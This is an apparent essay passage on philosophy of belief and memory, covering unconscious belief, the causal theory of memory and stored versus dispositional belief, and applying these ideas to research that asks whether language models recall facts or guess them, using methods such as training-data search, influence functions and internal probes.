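Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an exclusion argument of this kind to conclude that a model could have beliefs only about tokens. A teleological theory need not support that conclusion, even though training kept whatever helped to predict tokens. Natural selection kept whatever helped animals leave descendants, yet the monkeys' calls represent leopards, not numbers of descendants. The calls helped the monkeys reproduce by warning them of leopards. Similarly, a state inside a network might help to predict text by keeping track of which city is the capital of France, and so have that as its function.

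The comparison is limited because climbing a tree helps a monkey escape only if there is a real leopard, whatever the other monkeys believe. A model learning to predict text, as Hofweber and colleagues pointed out, does well by reproducing popular errors. A state that tracks what people write about the capital of France would therefore help the model predict text at least as well as one that tracks which city is the capital. Since people almost always write that it is Paris, training on this example would do little to favour either state over the other.

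## Two quiz contestants who do not know that they remember

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Belief* (2015) describes two quiz contestants, Kerry and Terry, who have forgotten learning things they did learn, whereas Swampman seems to remember things he never learned. Kerry read a good history of China many years ago. When the quiz turns to Chinese history, she thinks she knows nothing about it, but answers pop into her head and she gives them, believing they are random guesses. They are all correct because they come from memory traces, lasting states that reading the book left in her. Terry also read a history of China, forgot about it and believes he is guessing. His answers come from memory traces too, but they are all wrong because his book was full of mistakes.

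Nobody who saw only Terry's answer sheet would suspect that he had ever studied China. But if his book gave 1386 instead of 1368 as the year the Ming dynasty began, and made similar slips elsewhere, someone with a copy would see that his answers repeated them. The book alone would prove little, since people forget most of what they read. Together, the book and the answers would be strong evidence that he had this information before the quiz began. They would be better evidence than Kerry's correct answers, because she could have learned the right dates from a film or worked them out, whereas Terry could hardly have got 1386 from anything except that book.

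### Does Kerry know what she does not believe?

Kerry looks like an exception to the usual view that knowing something requires believing it, because she remembers the answers, and so seems to know them, but has no confidence in them. Williamson uses Terry to argue that she is not an exception:

1. Suppose that Kerry unconsciously knows the answers, because she remembers them.
2. Terry is in the same position, except that his book was wrong.
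3. Terry cannot know his answers, because nobody can know something false. So he must unconsciously believe them.
4. Kerry is no less sincere than Terry, so she unconsciously believes her answers too.

The third step is the easiest to resist. One could say that Terry has no belief about the Ming dynasty, only some misinformation that affects his guesses. Williamson can reply with his theory that believing something is being in a state that resembles knowledge in its immediate effects on action. Terry's state makes him write down dates just as Kerry's does, so if hers is knowledge, his is belief. Someone who rejects this theory needs another reason to accept the step. The argument also will not persuade someone who denies that Kerry knows the answers. Williamson concludes only that she *may* have unconscious knowledge and belief.

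On Schwitzgebel's account, Kerry poorly fits the stereotype of someone who believes that the Ming dynasty began in 1368. She wouldn't bet much on it, correct a friend who said otherwise, or be surprised to hear that the date was wrong. The best reason to attribute the belief to her is where her answer came from.

### Radford's unconfident examinee

Colin Radford told a similar story in 1966 to show that people can know things they don't believe. As Ambardekar recounts in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, Tom quizzes Jean, a French Canadian who insists he knows no English history. Jean hesitates, needs prompting and is fairly sure his answers are wrong. But he gets five out of ten right, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, 1603, and then says he may have learned that date on a course about Shakespeare. Radford thought Jean knew the date because he remembered it. If some of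 Jean's five wrong answers also came from the course, perhaps because he had misheard the lecturer, his case would combine Kerry's and Terry's, and Williamson's argument would apply to him.

Armstrong replied that Jean's case was not clear enough to test a theory of knowledge, and Radford answered that perhaps it was. To find out what people outside philosophy would say, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, wrote five stories of this kind and showed them to students. In one, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. Just as she is about to recall it, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, her mind goes blank, and she guesses "1603". Of thirty people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87 per cent said she did. Of thirty others asked whether she believed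 it, only 37 per cent said she did.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel wanted to show that Radford's verdict is common, so that philosophers who reject it have to argue against it. They did not claim that a survey could settle the matter. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, argue against the verdict by distinguishing two senses of "believe". In one, to believe something is to consciously endorse it at that moment, which Kate isn't doing. In the other, it is to have the information available, as people do with most of their beliefs even when asleep. Rose and Schaffer think Kate believes the date in this second sense, because she stored it while studying and the memory trace still guides her answer. Her panic only masks the belief. When they repeated the surveys with questions worded to bring out this sense of "believe", the results reversed.

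This is convincing about Kate, who will probably remember the date with full confidence once she calms down, but less so about Kerry. Nothing temporary is holding Kerry back, and she might go on calling her answer a guess for the rest of her life unless somebody showed her the book. Her low opinion of her own knowledge could be called the mask, but then the only sign of what it masks is the trace that produces her answers.

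### The causal theory of memory

Radford and Williamson both rely on a difference between remembering something and being right about it by luck. C. B. Martin, who later invented the electro-fink, and Max Deutscher tried to say what this difference is in their paper *Remembering* (1966). Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote their three conditions. In the case of a public event such as a car accident, someone remembers it only if:

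- they now represent it, in words, a picture or some other way, with reasonable accuracy;
- they observed it at the time; and
- their experience of it helped to produce a state in them, or a series of states, that in the end helped to produce what they now say or picture.

Martin and Deutscher were mainly concerned with memory for events, whereas Kerry remembers facts about China without remembering the evenings she spent reading. But Sven Bernecker has since developed a similar theory that covers facts, in which learning the fact takes the place of witnessing the event.

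A case in *Beyond the Causal Theory* (Michaelian and Robins, 2018) shows why the third condition is included. Roger goes to a magic show. An accident later destroys his memory of his past and leaves him prone to making up stories about it. By coincidence, one of these invented stories matches the show in every detail.

The missing link must be more than the fact that Kerry would not have said the date if she had not learned it, because that can be true of someone who doesn't remember. Martin and Deutscher showed this with the example of Kent, who has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first, and Gray then tells him all about it. Kent can now describe the first accident accurately. If it had never happened, Gray would have had nothing to tell him, and he would not be describing it now. Yet he doesn't remember the accident, because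 he has relearned it from Gray, as a stranger might have learned about it.

The proposal also wrongly excludes some cases of remembering. Suppose Kerry has a team-mate who would have whispered "1368" if she had hesitated. She would then have given the same answer even if she had never read the book, but she still remembers the answer, because the trace produced it and the team-mate kept quiet. For this reason Martin and Deutscher required only that the past experience be "operative" in producing the later state. A cause can be operative even if something else would have brought about the same result at the same time, as with Davidson's man who had two reasons to exercise.

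### Prompting and relearning

Kent meets the third condition as it stands, because his experience of the accident helped, through Gray, to produce what he now says. Martin and Deutscher therefore added a clause, which Langland-Hassan quotes in *Propping up the Causal Theory*. The clause requires that the experience itself produced the state that produces the representation "in the circumstances in which he is prompted". Kent does not meet this requirement, because the second accident destroyed the state that the first had left in him, and what he says now comes from a state that Gray's account produced.

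The clause has to allow for ordinary reminders, since people often remember only after a hint. How much the hint gives away doesn't settle whether Kent remembers, because Gray might tell him nearly everything and thereby revive a trace that had survived. Kent's adding something Gray had never mentioned, such as the colour of the other car, would suggest that this had happened. If he can repeat only what Gray told him, he has probably relearned it, though a surviving trace might happen to contain nothing that Gray left out.

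Martin and Deutscher rejected the simpler rule that the chain of causes must stay inside the person's body, which would exclude Kent because his chain runs through Gray. In one of their examples, a student who can't remember some chemical formulae burns them into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during the exam. The chain never leaves his body, yet he doesn't remember what he read. They also imagined creatures who receive a metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. While connected to the box, they remember as we do, without consulting it like a diary. The location of the trace therefore doesn't matter, provided that it functions as a trace in the brain does for us.

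A trace must also supply the content of what someone recalls. Michaelian and Robins vary Roger's story so that a hypnotist at the magic show leaves him highly suggestible. His friend Lane later describes the show to him while he is still suggestible, and Roger accepts every word. The lasting suggestibility caused by the show helps to produce Roger's account, but only by making him believe Lane. He would have accepted a description of a circus just as readily. Martin and Deutscher concluded that a trace must be a "structural analogue" of what the person experienced, as the groove of a record is of the music. Many later philosophers find this too specific about how brains store things, and require only that the trace represent what the person learned.

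Martin and Deutscher also held that people can remember without realising it, as when a painter thinks he has invented a scene that he actually saw as a child. Dorothea Debus objects that someone really remembers only if they are inclined to take the memory into account when judging what happened in the past. On this view the painter is not remembering, and a similar requirement for facts would count against Kerry, who gives her answers weight only when a quiz forces her to say something. A defender of the causal theory can reply that Debus has described what people normally do with memories they recognise as memories, and that failing to recognise a memory is a separate mistake, which the painter could hardly make if he had no memory of the scene.

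### Later attacks on memory traces

The causal theory was the standard view for decades, but research in psychology has made it controversial. *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (Frise 2018) summarises evidence that people rebuild what they learned when they recall it. People who study a list of related words often "remember" a word that fits the theme but was not on the list. A leading question can add details to a witness's memory. People usually store the gist of what they read, mix it with what they already knew, and fill in the rest when asked.

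Frise argues that if a belief is a stored representation, people have hardly any beliefs that they are not using at the moment, because memory keeps only fragments from which they can build a representation when they need one. He allows that a few well-memorised facts might survive intact, but thinks it would be odd if people had stored beliefs about those and nothing else. He does not choose between this view of belief and the dispositional one, on which people would still have most of their ordinary beliefs despite the research on memory.

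Another objection is to the classical theory's assumption that each trace comes from one event and allows someone to remember only that event. Langland-Hassan points out that many researchers now think a single trace can be shaped by many experiences and help people recall all of them. He compares such traces to a theatre's kitchen set, which the company can use for any kitchen scene. If each of a woman's childhood birthdays helped shape a trace, the fact that the trace produced her present memory can't determine which birthday she is remembering. Langland-Hassan wants to revise the causal theory to allow for this, but others have abandoned it. Michaelian came to hold that people remember an event from their own past whenever a reliable system for constructing scenes from that past represents the event accurately, whether or not a trace of it contributed. He found it hard to distinguish remembering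 from relearning on this view, and later decided that philosophers should not distinguish them.

The objection about shared traces is much weaker against stored belief than against memory of a particular event. Most people have come across the fact that Paris is the capital of France hundreds of times and could not name one of those occasions. If all those occasions contributed to a single state that now makes a person say "Paris", the person had the information before anyone asked, and it doesn't matter which occasion it came from.

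Frise's argument is harder to dismiss. One might reply that a stored belief requires less of a trace, so the fragments that the book left in Kerry might be enough if they reliably lead her to "1368", even though no part of her brain contains the whole sentence. Frise anticipates this reply and objects that memory also enables people to represent countless things that have never occurred to them, and it would be absurd to say that they already believe all of those.

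### A belief already held and a readiness to form one

Robert Audi named this problem in 1994 by distinguishing dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one a person already has but isn't thinking about. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief as soon as the question comes up. Most adults have believed since childhood that 7 + 5 = 12, but few have ever considered whether 347 + 286 = 633. Someone who does the addition now will come to believe it. On Audi's view, they were ready to believe it before but did not yet believe it. The woman in the windowless office was likewise ready to form a belief about the rain but did not yet have one.

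Unlike Audi, Rose and Schaffer say that people know and believe all sorts of simple sums they have never considered, because the answers are available to them, and that a normal person may have infinitely many such beliefs. If so, belief need not involve anything stored about the particular proposition, and it is less clear why Rose and Schaffer point to the stored date when they argue that Kate believes Elizabeth died in 1603. A student who could quickly work out the date from other facts would also have it available. Audi's distinction better explains why the stored date matters. Without the stored date, Kate would at most have been ready to form a belief, and in her panic she could not even have formed one.

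Terry's case suggests how to apply the distinction if memories are partly rebuilt. If his book had put the start of the Ming dynasty in 1387, he would have said 1387, and his other answers would have stayed the same. So something in him still holds what the book said about that date, however scattered it may be. The sum is different, because someone taught to carry digits wrongly might get 347 + 286 wrong but would also get thousands of other sums wrong. That person has kept a method, and the answer to this sum did not exist in them until they used it.

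Many real answers mix the two. Ambardekar describes Saraswati, whose textbooks never give the year of Elizabeth's death. She has read in one that Elizabeth died in the year the "Father of New France" sailed to Canada, and in another that Samuel de Champlain sailed there a year before a treaty of 1604. In the exam, she recalls that a statue of Champlain in Quebec bears the word "Père", infers that he is probably the "Father of New France" and writes "1603", without being sure enough to accept it. Ambardekar uses her case to defend Radford's conclusion, because he thinks she has just enough evidence for knowledge even though she suspends judgement. Her case differs from Kate's in how she arrives at the answer. Saraswati's memory traces helped to produce the right date, but they were traces of other facts, and she had no stored belief that Elizabeth died in 1603.

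### Williams's machine

Saraswati at least has reasons for her answer, whereas Kerry can't give any. In *Deciding to Believe* (1973), Bernard Williams asked what is characteristic of plain factual beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining. According to *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard course handout, one of his points was that people can base beliefs on evidence. He meant that a person can believe something *because* of the evidence, rather than just have both the belief and some evidence for it. Williams thought that this "because" was causal.

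As with memory, the chain of causes must be of the right kind. Suppose a fingerprint report startles a detective so much that she falls downstairs, and the blow to her head leaves her convinced that the butler is guilty. The report caused her belief, but it isn't her reason for holding it. People can also keep a belief after forgetting the evidence for it. Frise discusses Alvin Goldman's example of Ichabod, who formed a belief on excellent evidence ten years ago and has since forgotten all of that evidence, but still affirms the belief without hesitation. Goldman thinks Ichabod's belief is still justified. Kerry has also forgotten all her evidence but, unlike Ichabod, she has lost her confidence too.

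Williams thought knowledge was possible without belief, though not for Radford's reason. He imagined a machine with states that can be true or false. It bases these states on evidence and expresses them by making assertions. But the machine has no will, so it can't choose to assert something insincerely. Human belief is different, because people can keep quiet about what they believe or say the opposite. Williams thought we would be willing to credit the machine with a simple kind of knowledge, but not a simple kind of belief.

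Terry's case causes trouble for this verdict as well. Suppose a faulty instrument leads the machine to assert a falsehood in exactly the way it normally asserts truths. The state behind the assertion can't be knowledge, because it is mistaken. But it represents the world as being a certain way and is a response to evidence, so "belief" is the obvious word for it. It also isn't clear why a believer must be able to lie. If a drug forced a man to say whatever he took to be true, he would still have beliefs. Williams was right that the possibility of insincerity separates what people say from what they believe, and so gives us much of our reason for having a word for belief, but it doesn't follow that every believer must be capable of insincerity.

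### A fitting answer, past exposure and a surviving trace

The cases of Kerry and Terry suggest a test for whether someone held a belief before being asked about it. Their answer should fit the belief, they should have come across the information before, and that exposure should have left a lasting trace that carries the information and now produces the answer. The answer has to fit the source but need not be true, since Terry would fail if truth were required. Exposure can include one's own earlier thinking, so someone who did a sum yesterday and remembers the result today would pass.

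| Case | Fitting answer | Past exposure | Surviving trace that produces the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerry and Terry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A lucky guesser who has never read about China | Yes | No | No |
| Someone adding 347 and 286 for the first time | Yes | No | No, only a method |
| Roger, whose invented story matches the show | Yes | Yes | No |
| The student with formulae on his palm | Yes | Yes | No, only marks that he consults |
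| Saraswati | Yes | Only to related facts | Only of related facts |
| Kate, if she had left the page blank | No | Yes | Yes, but it produces no answer |
| Swampman | Yes | No | A state produces the answer, but no exposure left it |

Kent is missing from the table because the verdict on him depends on whether the relevant exposure is the accident or Gray's account of it. No trace of the accident survives in him, so he doesn't remember it. But a trace of Gray's account does survive, and if someone asks him about the accident a week later, he already believes that it happened. So relearning is a counterexample to a theory of remembering but not to a theory of stored belief. It still matters to anyone asking whether earlier information was really lost, including researchers who try to remove facts from language models.

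If the test were a definition, everyone with a stored belief would have to pass it. Kate would fail if she wrote nothing, even though her belief would be as secure as before. One could ask instead what she would write if she were calm, but then one would again have to say what counts as normal conditions. Swampman would fail too, and defenders of the history claim and their opponents disagree about whether he has beliefs. A definition that required past exposure would settle that dispute in favour of the history claim without an argument.

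Passing the test isn't enough for belief either. Ryle's parrot has heard "Socrates is mortal" before, and a surviving trace of the sentence produces the squawk. The parrot passes, as Kerry does, but it could not use the sentence for anything else. The test rules out luck and working things out on the spot, so it is better suited to detecting stored information than belief. It is reasonable to call Kerry's stored information a belief because she is a person with many other beliefs, and if someone showed her the old book she could begin to rely on the date, argue from it and correct her friends. Researchers can apply the same test to a language model's answers, but a pass would leave open whether the model is more like Kerry or the parrot.

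## Whether a model recalled a fact or guessed it

A language model may say that the children's author Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because it has stored that fact, or because her name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to point out that a correct answer doesn't show how a model arrived at it. The test that Kerry and Terry passed required a fitting answer, past exposure, and a surviving trace that produces the answer. The model's answer is fitting in either case, and its training text almost certainly mentioned where Lindgren was born, but it is uncertain whether a trace of that text produced the answer.

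### What one right answer is worth

Some questions are better than others at separating recall from a heuristic, or rule of thumb. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a tester begins by thinking it equally likely that a model answers a question about someone's birthplace from a stored fact or from the sound of the name. Recall gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, and the name heuristic gives it 60 per cent of the time. If the model answers correctly, the probability that it used recall is

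(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.475 / 0.775 ≈ 61%

The right answer raises the probability that the model recalled the fact from 50 to only 61 per cent, because the heuristic would often have produced the same answer.

Roald Dahl also wrote for children and had a Scandinavian name, but he was born in Wales. Suppose that on questions like this, where the name misleads, the heuristic is right only 5 per cent of the time. If the model answers "Wales", the probability of recall is now

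0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025) = 95%

It would take seven right answers to ordinary questions to be as convincing, even if the model used the same method for all seven and its mistakes were unrelated. If the model answers "Norway" instead, the probability that it recalled the answer falls to 5 per cent.

These figures hold only if recall and the name heuristic are the only possibilities, and if recall is as reliable for Dahl as for anyone else. They also apply only to the answer about Dahl. A model could have stored his birthplace and still guess Lindgren's country from her name. Asking which town Lindgren came from wouldn't settle this. Her name gives no clue to the town, so the answer "Vimmerby" would show that the model has stored it, but the model may still have used her name when it answered "Sweden".

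### Four ways to complete a sentence

Saynova and colleagues devised a method called PRISM for collecting prompts where it is fairly clear how a particular model arrives at its answer. Most of the prompts are unfinished statements of fact, such as "Tokyo is the capital city of". The method makes three checks:

- Is the model stating a fact at all? If the prompt is about a birthplace, for example, the model has to continue with a place.
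- Is it confident? The same continuation has to be among the model's three likeliest for at least five rewordings of the prompt.
- Could a heuristic explain the continuation?

The checks separate four cases, illustrated here with completions by GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

| Case | States a fact | Confident | Heuristic | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text prediction | No | – | – | "Benjamin later joined a number of other *clubs*" |
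| Guesswork | Yes | No | – | "Joseph Clay was originally from *Ohio*" |
| Heuristic | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of *Ukraine*" |
| Exact recall | Yes | Yes | No | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of *Singapore*" |

The researchers looked for three heuristics. A model may copy part of the question, as when it says that San Salcos is the capital of "Sal". It may guess from a person's name, so they asked each model in which countries the name was common and checked whether its answer was one of them. It may also guess from the wording alone, so they replaced the name with "he", "she" or "it" and checked whether the answer still came up.

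Saynova and colleagues used invented names, such as Serok Nuvrome, for the heuristic cases so that the model could not have stored anything about them. For the recall cases they used real subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more than a thousand views, reasoning that models are more likely to have memorised facts about popular subjects. They kept only correct completions that none of the three heuristics could explain.

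These strict rules produce clear examples but do not classify every answer. The sentence about Lindgren would probably not count as exact recall, because the check on names would flag it, even if the model had recalled her birthplace. A model in Terry's position would not count either, because the mistakes it had stored would not be correct completions.

Earlier researchers had been less strict about separating recall from guessing. Kevin Meng and colleagues, whose editing experiments Budding discusses, used 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly to draw conclusions about how the model stores facts. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of these completions probably relied on heuristics, and that 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them.

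### What recall looks like inside the network

Saynova and colleagues then used Meng's method to trace causes in each group of prompts. They disrupted the network's activity, which made the original completion less probable, then restored the activity at each place in turn and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

For exact recall in GPT-2 XL, the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject's name, where Meng and colleagues had concluded that the network retrieves stored facts. For guesswork and general text prediction, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, and for heuristics no single place was decisive. The two Llama 2 models in the study gave similar results.

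When the researchers mixed the three kinds of factual prompt in roughly equal numbers, the average looked like recall, although only a third of the prompts were recall cases. So an average over correct answers can suggest that a model retrieves facts in a certain way when it retrieves only some of them that way.

In another experiment, the researchers blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the end of the prompt, where the network predicts the next token. This lowered the probability of GPT-2 XL's original completion by about 80 per cent for exact recall, 40 per cent for guesswork and 7 per cent for general text prediction. It had almost no effect on the heuristic cases. That is puzzling if the model was guessing from the name, since it would need information from the name to do so, but the heuristic cases also included prompts whose wording alone suggested the answer.

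The differences were large enough for a small program to sort prompts into the four groups using only the causal tracing results. It was right 72 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

This is good evidence that exact recall works differently inside these models. But the recall prompts were all about well-known subjects and the heuristic prompts were all about invented ones, so the internal difference may partly reflect whether the name was in the model's training data. A better comparison would use two famous people, one whose birthplace the model recalls and one whose birthplace it infers from the name. The three checks for heuristics also missed some cases, such as when GPT-2 XL confidently gave philosophy as the field of the invented "Nina Schopenhauer", presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer.

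A model could also use both methods at once. It might have stored Lindgren's birthplace and also respond to the sound of her name, when either would have been enough to produce "Sweden". This is like Davidson's example of a man who had two reasons to exercise. It would then be wrong to insist that the answer was only recalled or only inferred.

### Did the training text contain the answer?

Saynova and colleagues had to estimate from Wikipedia page views what their models had probably seen. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, could search the training text itself. They studied nanochat, a family of small language models whose developers pre-trained them entirely on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of about 97 million web documents. They took 14,180 questions from two standard sets and looked for each answer in three steps:

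1. A search program picked out the hundred documents that best matched the question.
2. Another program checked whether any of these documents contained the answer word for word.
3. A language model read the passage around each match and judged whether it really answered the question.

The last step removes coincidental matches. For example, the correct answer to a question about when the 2018 baseball season started was March 29. One of the documents contained that date, but only as the pitcher Cy Young's birthday.

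Gu and colleagues call a question "supported" if at least one document passed all three steps. This was true of 66.2 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and 70.9 per cent of those in SQuAD, which are about passages from Wikipedia. They then asked a nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights to answer the questions without looking anything up.

| Question set | Right answers, supported questions | Right answers, unsupported questions |
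|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| SQuAD | 11.4% | 1.5% |

The model hardly ever gave a right answer that the search had not found in its training text, so lucky guesses can't explain most of its successes. But it also failed on more than 80 per cent of the questions whose answers the search did find, so exposure to a fact evidently doesn't guarantee a trace that can produce the answer. Repetition helps. Models of this size and slightly larger ones were more than twice as accurate when over fifty documents contained the answer as when five or fewer did. The smallest models, which got almost everything wrong, did not improve with repetition.

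The results are less informative about questions like the one about Lindgren, because "Sweden" is easy to guess. One of the unsupported questions asked who sang "I Ran All the Way Home", and the answer, the Impalas, is almost impossible to guess. If the question about Lindgren were in the collection, it would probably count as supported, but the model might still guess the answer from her name. A question could also count as unsupported because the search missed a document, or because the only relevant document worded the answer differently.

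### Why a matching document is not yet a cause

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches a model's training data for the wording of its answer. The system works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data (3.2 billion documents for one of the models). It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps those least likely to be common phrases, and displays up to ten documents containing each one. This takes about four and a half seconds. For example, when the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found web pages containing the same words.

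Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the model's answer, or as evidence that it is true. The model might have written the same sentence even if a particular page had been missing from its training data, because many other pages say the same thing. And if the model guesses from Astrid Lindgren's name that she was born in Sweden, OLMoTrace can still find pages with the same words. Similarly, the magic show matched Roger's invented story in every detail but was not its source.

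The lack of a match also proves little, because a model can reword what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly at finding the source of longer pieces of code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving only short fragments that many documents shared.

Researchers can test such methods on information whose source they already know. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) further trained nine models on documents called FakeWiki, asked them questions about it, and tested how well search methods found the documents that supported the answers. They included decoy documents on the same topic that lacked the crucial fact. The best existing method scored 37.3 per cent on a measure of how many supporting documents appeared in its first ten results, and a method they trained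 for the task scored 52.2 per cent. Even this method identifies documents that support an answer without showing which of them caused the model to give it.

### Estimating what a document changed

Influence functions are meant to get closer to causes. They estimate how a model's answer would change if its developers removed one document from the training text and trained the model again. Really doing this would require a separate training run for every document, so researchers estimate the effect from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the basic formula, which in simpler notation is

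influence of document *d* on answer *a* = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(d) is a list with one number for each weight in the network, showing how slightly changing that weight would affect the model's error in predicting the document. The list g(a) does the same for the answer. H is a table of numbers describing how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change. The formula uses its inverse, H⁻¹, to account for some weights being easier to shift than others. Roughly, the score is high if weight changes that help the model predict the document also help it give the answer.

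The formula assumes that training has brought the error to a minimum, which it rarely does. Retraining a model also involves chance, so its answers can change even if nobody removes anything.

A more basic problem is that many documents can state the same fact. If thousands of them say that Paris is the capital of France, the model will still say "Paris" after any one is removed from its training data. By this measure, each document would have almost no influence, although together they explain the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues mention the general problem that removing single documents can miss the effect of a group. Similarly, Kerry's memory produced her answer even though her team-mate would otherwise have supplied it.

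Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions by retraining small models. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that expressed a certain fact or showed a grammatical pattern. If only the first model preferred the correct statement to the alternatives, it had probably learned the fact or pattern from the removed sentences. They checked whether influence functions gave those sentences the highest scores. On average, the highest-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern itself.

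*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reached a related conclusion with a much larger model. An ordinary word search was better than the best influence method at finding documents that stated a fact. This may partly be a weakness of the influence method, but the paper also points out that a document can influence an answer without stating it.

For example, a page about a different Astrid from Sweden could make a model more likely to say that Lindgren was born there. The page would be a cause of the answer, but it would have strengthened the name heuristic without leaving any trace of Lindgren's birthplace, much as the hypnotist at Roger's magic show made him ready to believe whatever Lane told him. So even a perfect influence score would not separate recall from a heuristic unless someone also read the most influential documents to see whether they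 were about Lindgren or about other people with similar names. The surest way to find out what a document contributed is to change what the model was taught, as Sindlinger and colleagues did on a small scale.

### Facts a model never says

A wrong answer can be as misleading as a right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that models had stored but did not express. They defined knowledge by how well a method of scoring answers ranks correct ones above wrong ones. For a given question, they pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and calculate

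K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

If K is 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

The score can come from the model's outputs, such as how likely it is to produce each answer, or how likely it is to reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from the network's internal activity. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on a separate set of about 2,000 questions to predict from this activity whether an answer was correct.

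One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" only about 1 per cent. The list of answers contained two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma was to produce them put the correct answer above the wrong one in three pairs, so K was 0.375. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight.

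The researchers asked three models about 1,700 questions on authors, record labels, manufacturers and people's spouses, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. On average, K was 40 per cent higher for the probe than for the best score based on the model's open behaviour. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

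In 7.2 per cent of cases, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and assigned the standard correct answer a probability below 1 per cent, yet the probe ranked the correct answers above all the wrong ones. Someone judging by the sampled answers would conclude that the model had never learned the fact, and asking another thousand times would probably not change that conclusion.

Tests that rely only on a model's answers can therefore credit it with a stored fact when it used a heuristic, or miss a stored fact that it doesn't produce. This doesn't refute the claim that behaviour is enough for belief, because that claim concerns everything a model would do. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question, and another wording might have brought out the answer. Asking the models whether a proposed answer was correct already revealed more than their own answers did, but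 it was not always enough. Gemma, for example, was equally sure that "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" were correct.

It is also unclear whether the probe found beliefs, because its success doesn't show that the model uses the information, which Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth criterion requires. The probe might even have ranked the right answer first for some other reason. For example, it might favour "Volvo Buses" because the question contains "Volvo". Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing subjects where the answers are hard to guess. But they added many of the correct answers themselves, while the wrong ones came from the model. They could check whether this matters by also adding wrong answers that the model was just as unlikely to produce. If the probe often ranked those first as well, it would be detecting something other than the truth.

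### What would make a recalled fact knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues point out that knowing Paris is the capital of France may also require knowing that Paris is in France, but they leave such related facts out of their definition. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compare five definitions that differ on the role of related facts and on how the belief must come about. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with each definition.

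| Definition of knowledge | What a model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Confidence in the fact and in everything that follows from it, with no conflicting beliefs | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Confidence in the fact, and a justification such as sound reasoning or training text that states it | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
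| Knowledge as a basic state | The fact in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | A true belief that it reached by aiming only at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive accuracy | Confidence in the fact and, for the most part, in its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The third definition is a poor match for Timothy Williamson's view, which it is meant to express. Williamson thinks that knowledge can't be analysed as belief plus something else, and this doesn't commit him to a bank of stored facts. So people who rejected the definition may not disagree with him.

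Fierro and colleagues illustrate the definitions by asking Llama 3 8B about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and platypuses do. Taken literally, the last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals. Fierro and colleagues concluded that, under the first definition, the model didn't know that platypuses are mammals, although it did under the second and fifth.

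The first definition is too strict. People who say that mammals don't lay eggs are usually stating a generalisation with exceptions, just as when they say that traffic slows down at five o'clock. We don't conclude from this that they don't know what a platypus is. A definition that requires belief in everything that follows from a fact is also too demanding for people, who never notice most of the consequences of what they know.

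The definitions also differ on the model that says "Sweden" because of Lindgren's name. If it is confident, draws the right conclusions and never contradicts itself, then it knows where she was born by the first definition. It is less clear whether it has a justification in the sense of the second. Researchers could easily find training text that states her birthplace, but that text would be a strange justification for an answer that didn't come from it.

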